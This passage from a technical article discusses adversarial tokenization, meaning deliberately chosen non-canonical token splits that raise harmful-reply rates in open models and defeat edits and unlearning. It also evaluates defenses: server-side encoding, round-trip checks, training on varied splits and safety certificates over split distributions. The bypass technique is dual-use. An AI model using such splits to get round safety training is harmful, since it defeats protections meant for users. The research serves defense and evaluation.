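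The models also rely on these rebuilt words. When Yang and colleagues removed them from the activations starting at an early layer, accuracy fell substantially, but starting at a late layer had little effect. The amount of recovery doesn't by itself explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On one set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54 percent of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70 percent and lost 35.8 points.

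Safety training appears to be less robust to alternative splits than comprehension is. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that deliberately chosen splits of a prompt raised the rate of harmful replies from open models. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found a similar weakness in later changes to a model's knowledge. Edits and unlearning that worked on canonical prompts failed on 38.6 percent of alternative splits.

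Geh and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the scale of training. Pre-training uses a vast amount of text, so a model learns to connect a word's meaning with many of its possible tokenizations. Safety training is a much smaller, later adjustment, and its effect may not extend far beyond the canonically tokenized prompts it used.

Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning is also small compared with pre-training, yet Zheng and colleagues found that it was enough for models to reply fluently to prompts in unusual tokens. Perhaps a fluent reply depends mainly on the template's markers, which stay the same, while a refusal depends on recognizing what the request is about. None of these studies tests that idea directly.

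### Keeping unusual tokens out

A provider can prevent users from choosing the tokens by accepting only text and encoding it on its own servers. This removes a useful feature for some users, because fine-tuning and some other tasks may require direct access to tokens. The restriction also can't protect a model with published weights. Chat templates can change a message's tokens between calls, so the provider still has to keep the template fixed and check the final token sequence.

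A service that accepts tokens can decode them to text and encode the text again before running the model. Geh and colleagues call this a complete solution only if every token has its own text, and they report 8,381 pairs of tokens with the same text in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Most of the Llama pairs probably come from tokens that hold only part of a character, which common software decodes to the same substitute symbol. A group of 787 such tokens would form 309,291 pairs. If so, decoding to raw bytes would avoid most of the problem. Tokens with identical bytes do less harm, because decoding them preserves the text and encoding it again still produces the canonical tokens.

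The service could instead reject any token input that fails the round-trip test. This leaves accepted input unchanged but blocks honest users who return a model's own non-canonical output. If 1 percent of responses are non-canonical, independently of each other, about 40 percent of conversations with 50 responses will contain at least one and fail the test. To avoid rejecting these conversations, the service could keep a record of the tokens it generated and test only what the user added. The conversations would still contain non-canonical tokens, so a certificate for their canonical versions would not apply.

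### Testing and training on varied splits

If unusual tokens can reach the model, a developer can repeat the safety tests on a sample of splits. A uniform sample will contain mostly very fine splits and few close to the canonical one. Drawing separate samples of splits with a few, a moderate number and many extra tokens would cover the range better. The tests should also include every language the claim covers. Even a large sample can miss a rare split with a high probability of harm.

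Training on varied splits can make a model more robust, though the results differ between studies. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a game about the letters in words. After training on canonical tokens, the model was 94.0 percent accurate on canonical prompts, 64.2 percent on random splits and 6.1 percent on splits chosen to cause errors. Training instead on splits drawn uniformly at random, at a fixed distance from the canonical tokens, raised accuracy on the chosen splits to 69.6 percent. Accuracy on canonical prompts did not fall, and with enough variation in training, the drop in accuracy on random splits disappeared.

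Leaving the model unchanged and putting examples with varied splits in the prompt takes less compute. With ten canonically split examples, random splits reduced a larger Llama model's accuracy on the same game from 83.9 to 70.3 percent. With ten examples in varied splits, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 81.8 percent. The benefit was smaller on general benchmarks.

Ghosh and Jyothi found a weaker effect from fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on English science questions, with up to 30 tokenized copies of each, and tested it in all their languages. With the most varied training set, average accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent. But accuracy on canonical prompts rose by about as much, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent, so the relative drop from canonical to random splits hardly changed (8.5 percent before training and 8.6 after). Part of the reason may be that they had only 1,116 original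 questions, compared with 10,000 training examples in the letter game.

Neither study measured refusals of harmful requests, so the benefit for safety is uncertain. Training on varied splits can also make a model assign more probability to non-canonical outputs, as happened with the small model that Steger and colleagues trained from scratch. Varying only the prompts and keeping the training responses canonical should limit this side effect, and a developer could check by measuring the canonical share again.

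When an edit failed on some token splits, Baser and colleagues included those splits in later edits. Fewer splits then failed, but the edits also changed more of the model's neighbouring knowledge.

### Widening a certificate to a distribution of splits

A developer can extend a certificate from one token sequence to a stated distribution of splits. Let D(u) be the probability that the prompt text s arrives as the token sequence u. The average probability of the event is then

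$$H_D = \sum_{u:\ \kappa(u) = s} D(u)\, P(E \mid u)$$

Suppose that the prompt is "cab", in the small vocabulary used earlier, and that a certain reply has these invented probabilities:

| Prompt tokens | Probability of this split | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.90 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| [ca, b] | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| [c, ab] | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| [c, a, b] | 0.02 | 40 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

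The reply's average probability over this distribution is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below one in a billion, but its probability given the prompt [c, a, b] is not.

If D includes only a few splits, the developer can compute an upper bound B(u) for each and average the bounds. If there are too many, the developer can check a set A of them and count every other split as if it always led to the event:

$$H_D \le \sum_{u \in A} D(u)\, B(u) + \bigl(1 - D(A)\bigr)$$

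Here D(A) is the total probability of the splits in A. If the developer left out only [c, a, b] in the example, the bound would be slightly above 0.02. For a one-in-a-billion claim, the unchecked splits must have a total probability below one in a billion.

Sampling gives a weaker statement. Suppose that a developer draws 1,000 splits independently from D and proves that each gives a harmful response with a probability of at most t, a limit fixed in advance. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit then shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the splits which exceed t have a total probability of at most

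$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

Nothing limits the probability of harm for those remaining splits, so the bound on the average is t + 0.003. Reducing the 0.003 term to one in a billion would require a separate certificate for each of about three billion splits.

The certificate must also specify the distribution of splits, because a result for prompts with a few random extra splits may not hold for character-level prompts. If another distribution D′ never gives any split more than c times its probability under D, then the average under D′ is at most c times H_D. If D′ includes a split that D excludes, no such c exists.

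### Why an average gives no worst-case bound

A user who can choose the prompt's tokens doesn't have to draw them from D. The average limits the probability for a particular split only through

$$P(E \mid u) \le \frac{H_D}{D(u)}$$

For [c, a, b], this gives 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.02, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁹, a valid bound but 50 times the average. For a uniform distribution over N splits, the factor is N. A one-paragraph abstract can have more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations, so under that distribution one split could produce a harmful response every time and still add less than 10⁻²⁶⁷ to the average. Results on particular splits can be far from the average. In the letter game, accuracy was 64.2 percent on random splits and 6.1 percent on chosen ones. The lower figure is only the worst the researchers found, and other splits might reduce accuracy further.

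When a prompt has few tokenizations, the developer can certify each one and report the highest bound as a true worst case. Ghosh and Jyothi found that, under Qwen3's tokenizer, Gujarati sentences had about 13 tokenizations on average and many Armenian sentences had only one. Under Gemma 3's tokenizer, the average for Gujarati was about 10⁶⁰. For longer prompts, a developer can certify the canonical sequence and every sequence that splits one of its tokens in two, but the result would hold only if the service rejected every other tokenization.

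Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the output can change in the worst case. The limit grows with the square root of the permitted distance from the canonical tokens. But it applies to a simplified, single-layer model, and it limits each prompt's worst-case change only on average over many prompts. It therefore can't support a one-in-a-billion claim about one prompt in a full-sized model.

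A guarantee that holds for every prompt avoids the problem. VALID, the domain certification method, compares each response with a guide model that isn't given the prompt, so its upper bound on a response's probability is the same however the prompt is tokenized. Near-access-free guarantees also hold for every prompt, but a developer has to bound the safe model's probability separately for each tokenization of the prompt.
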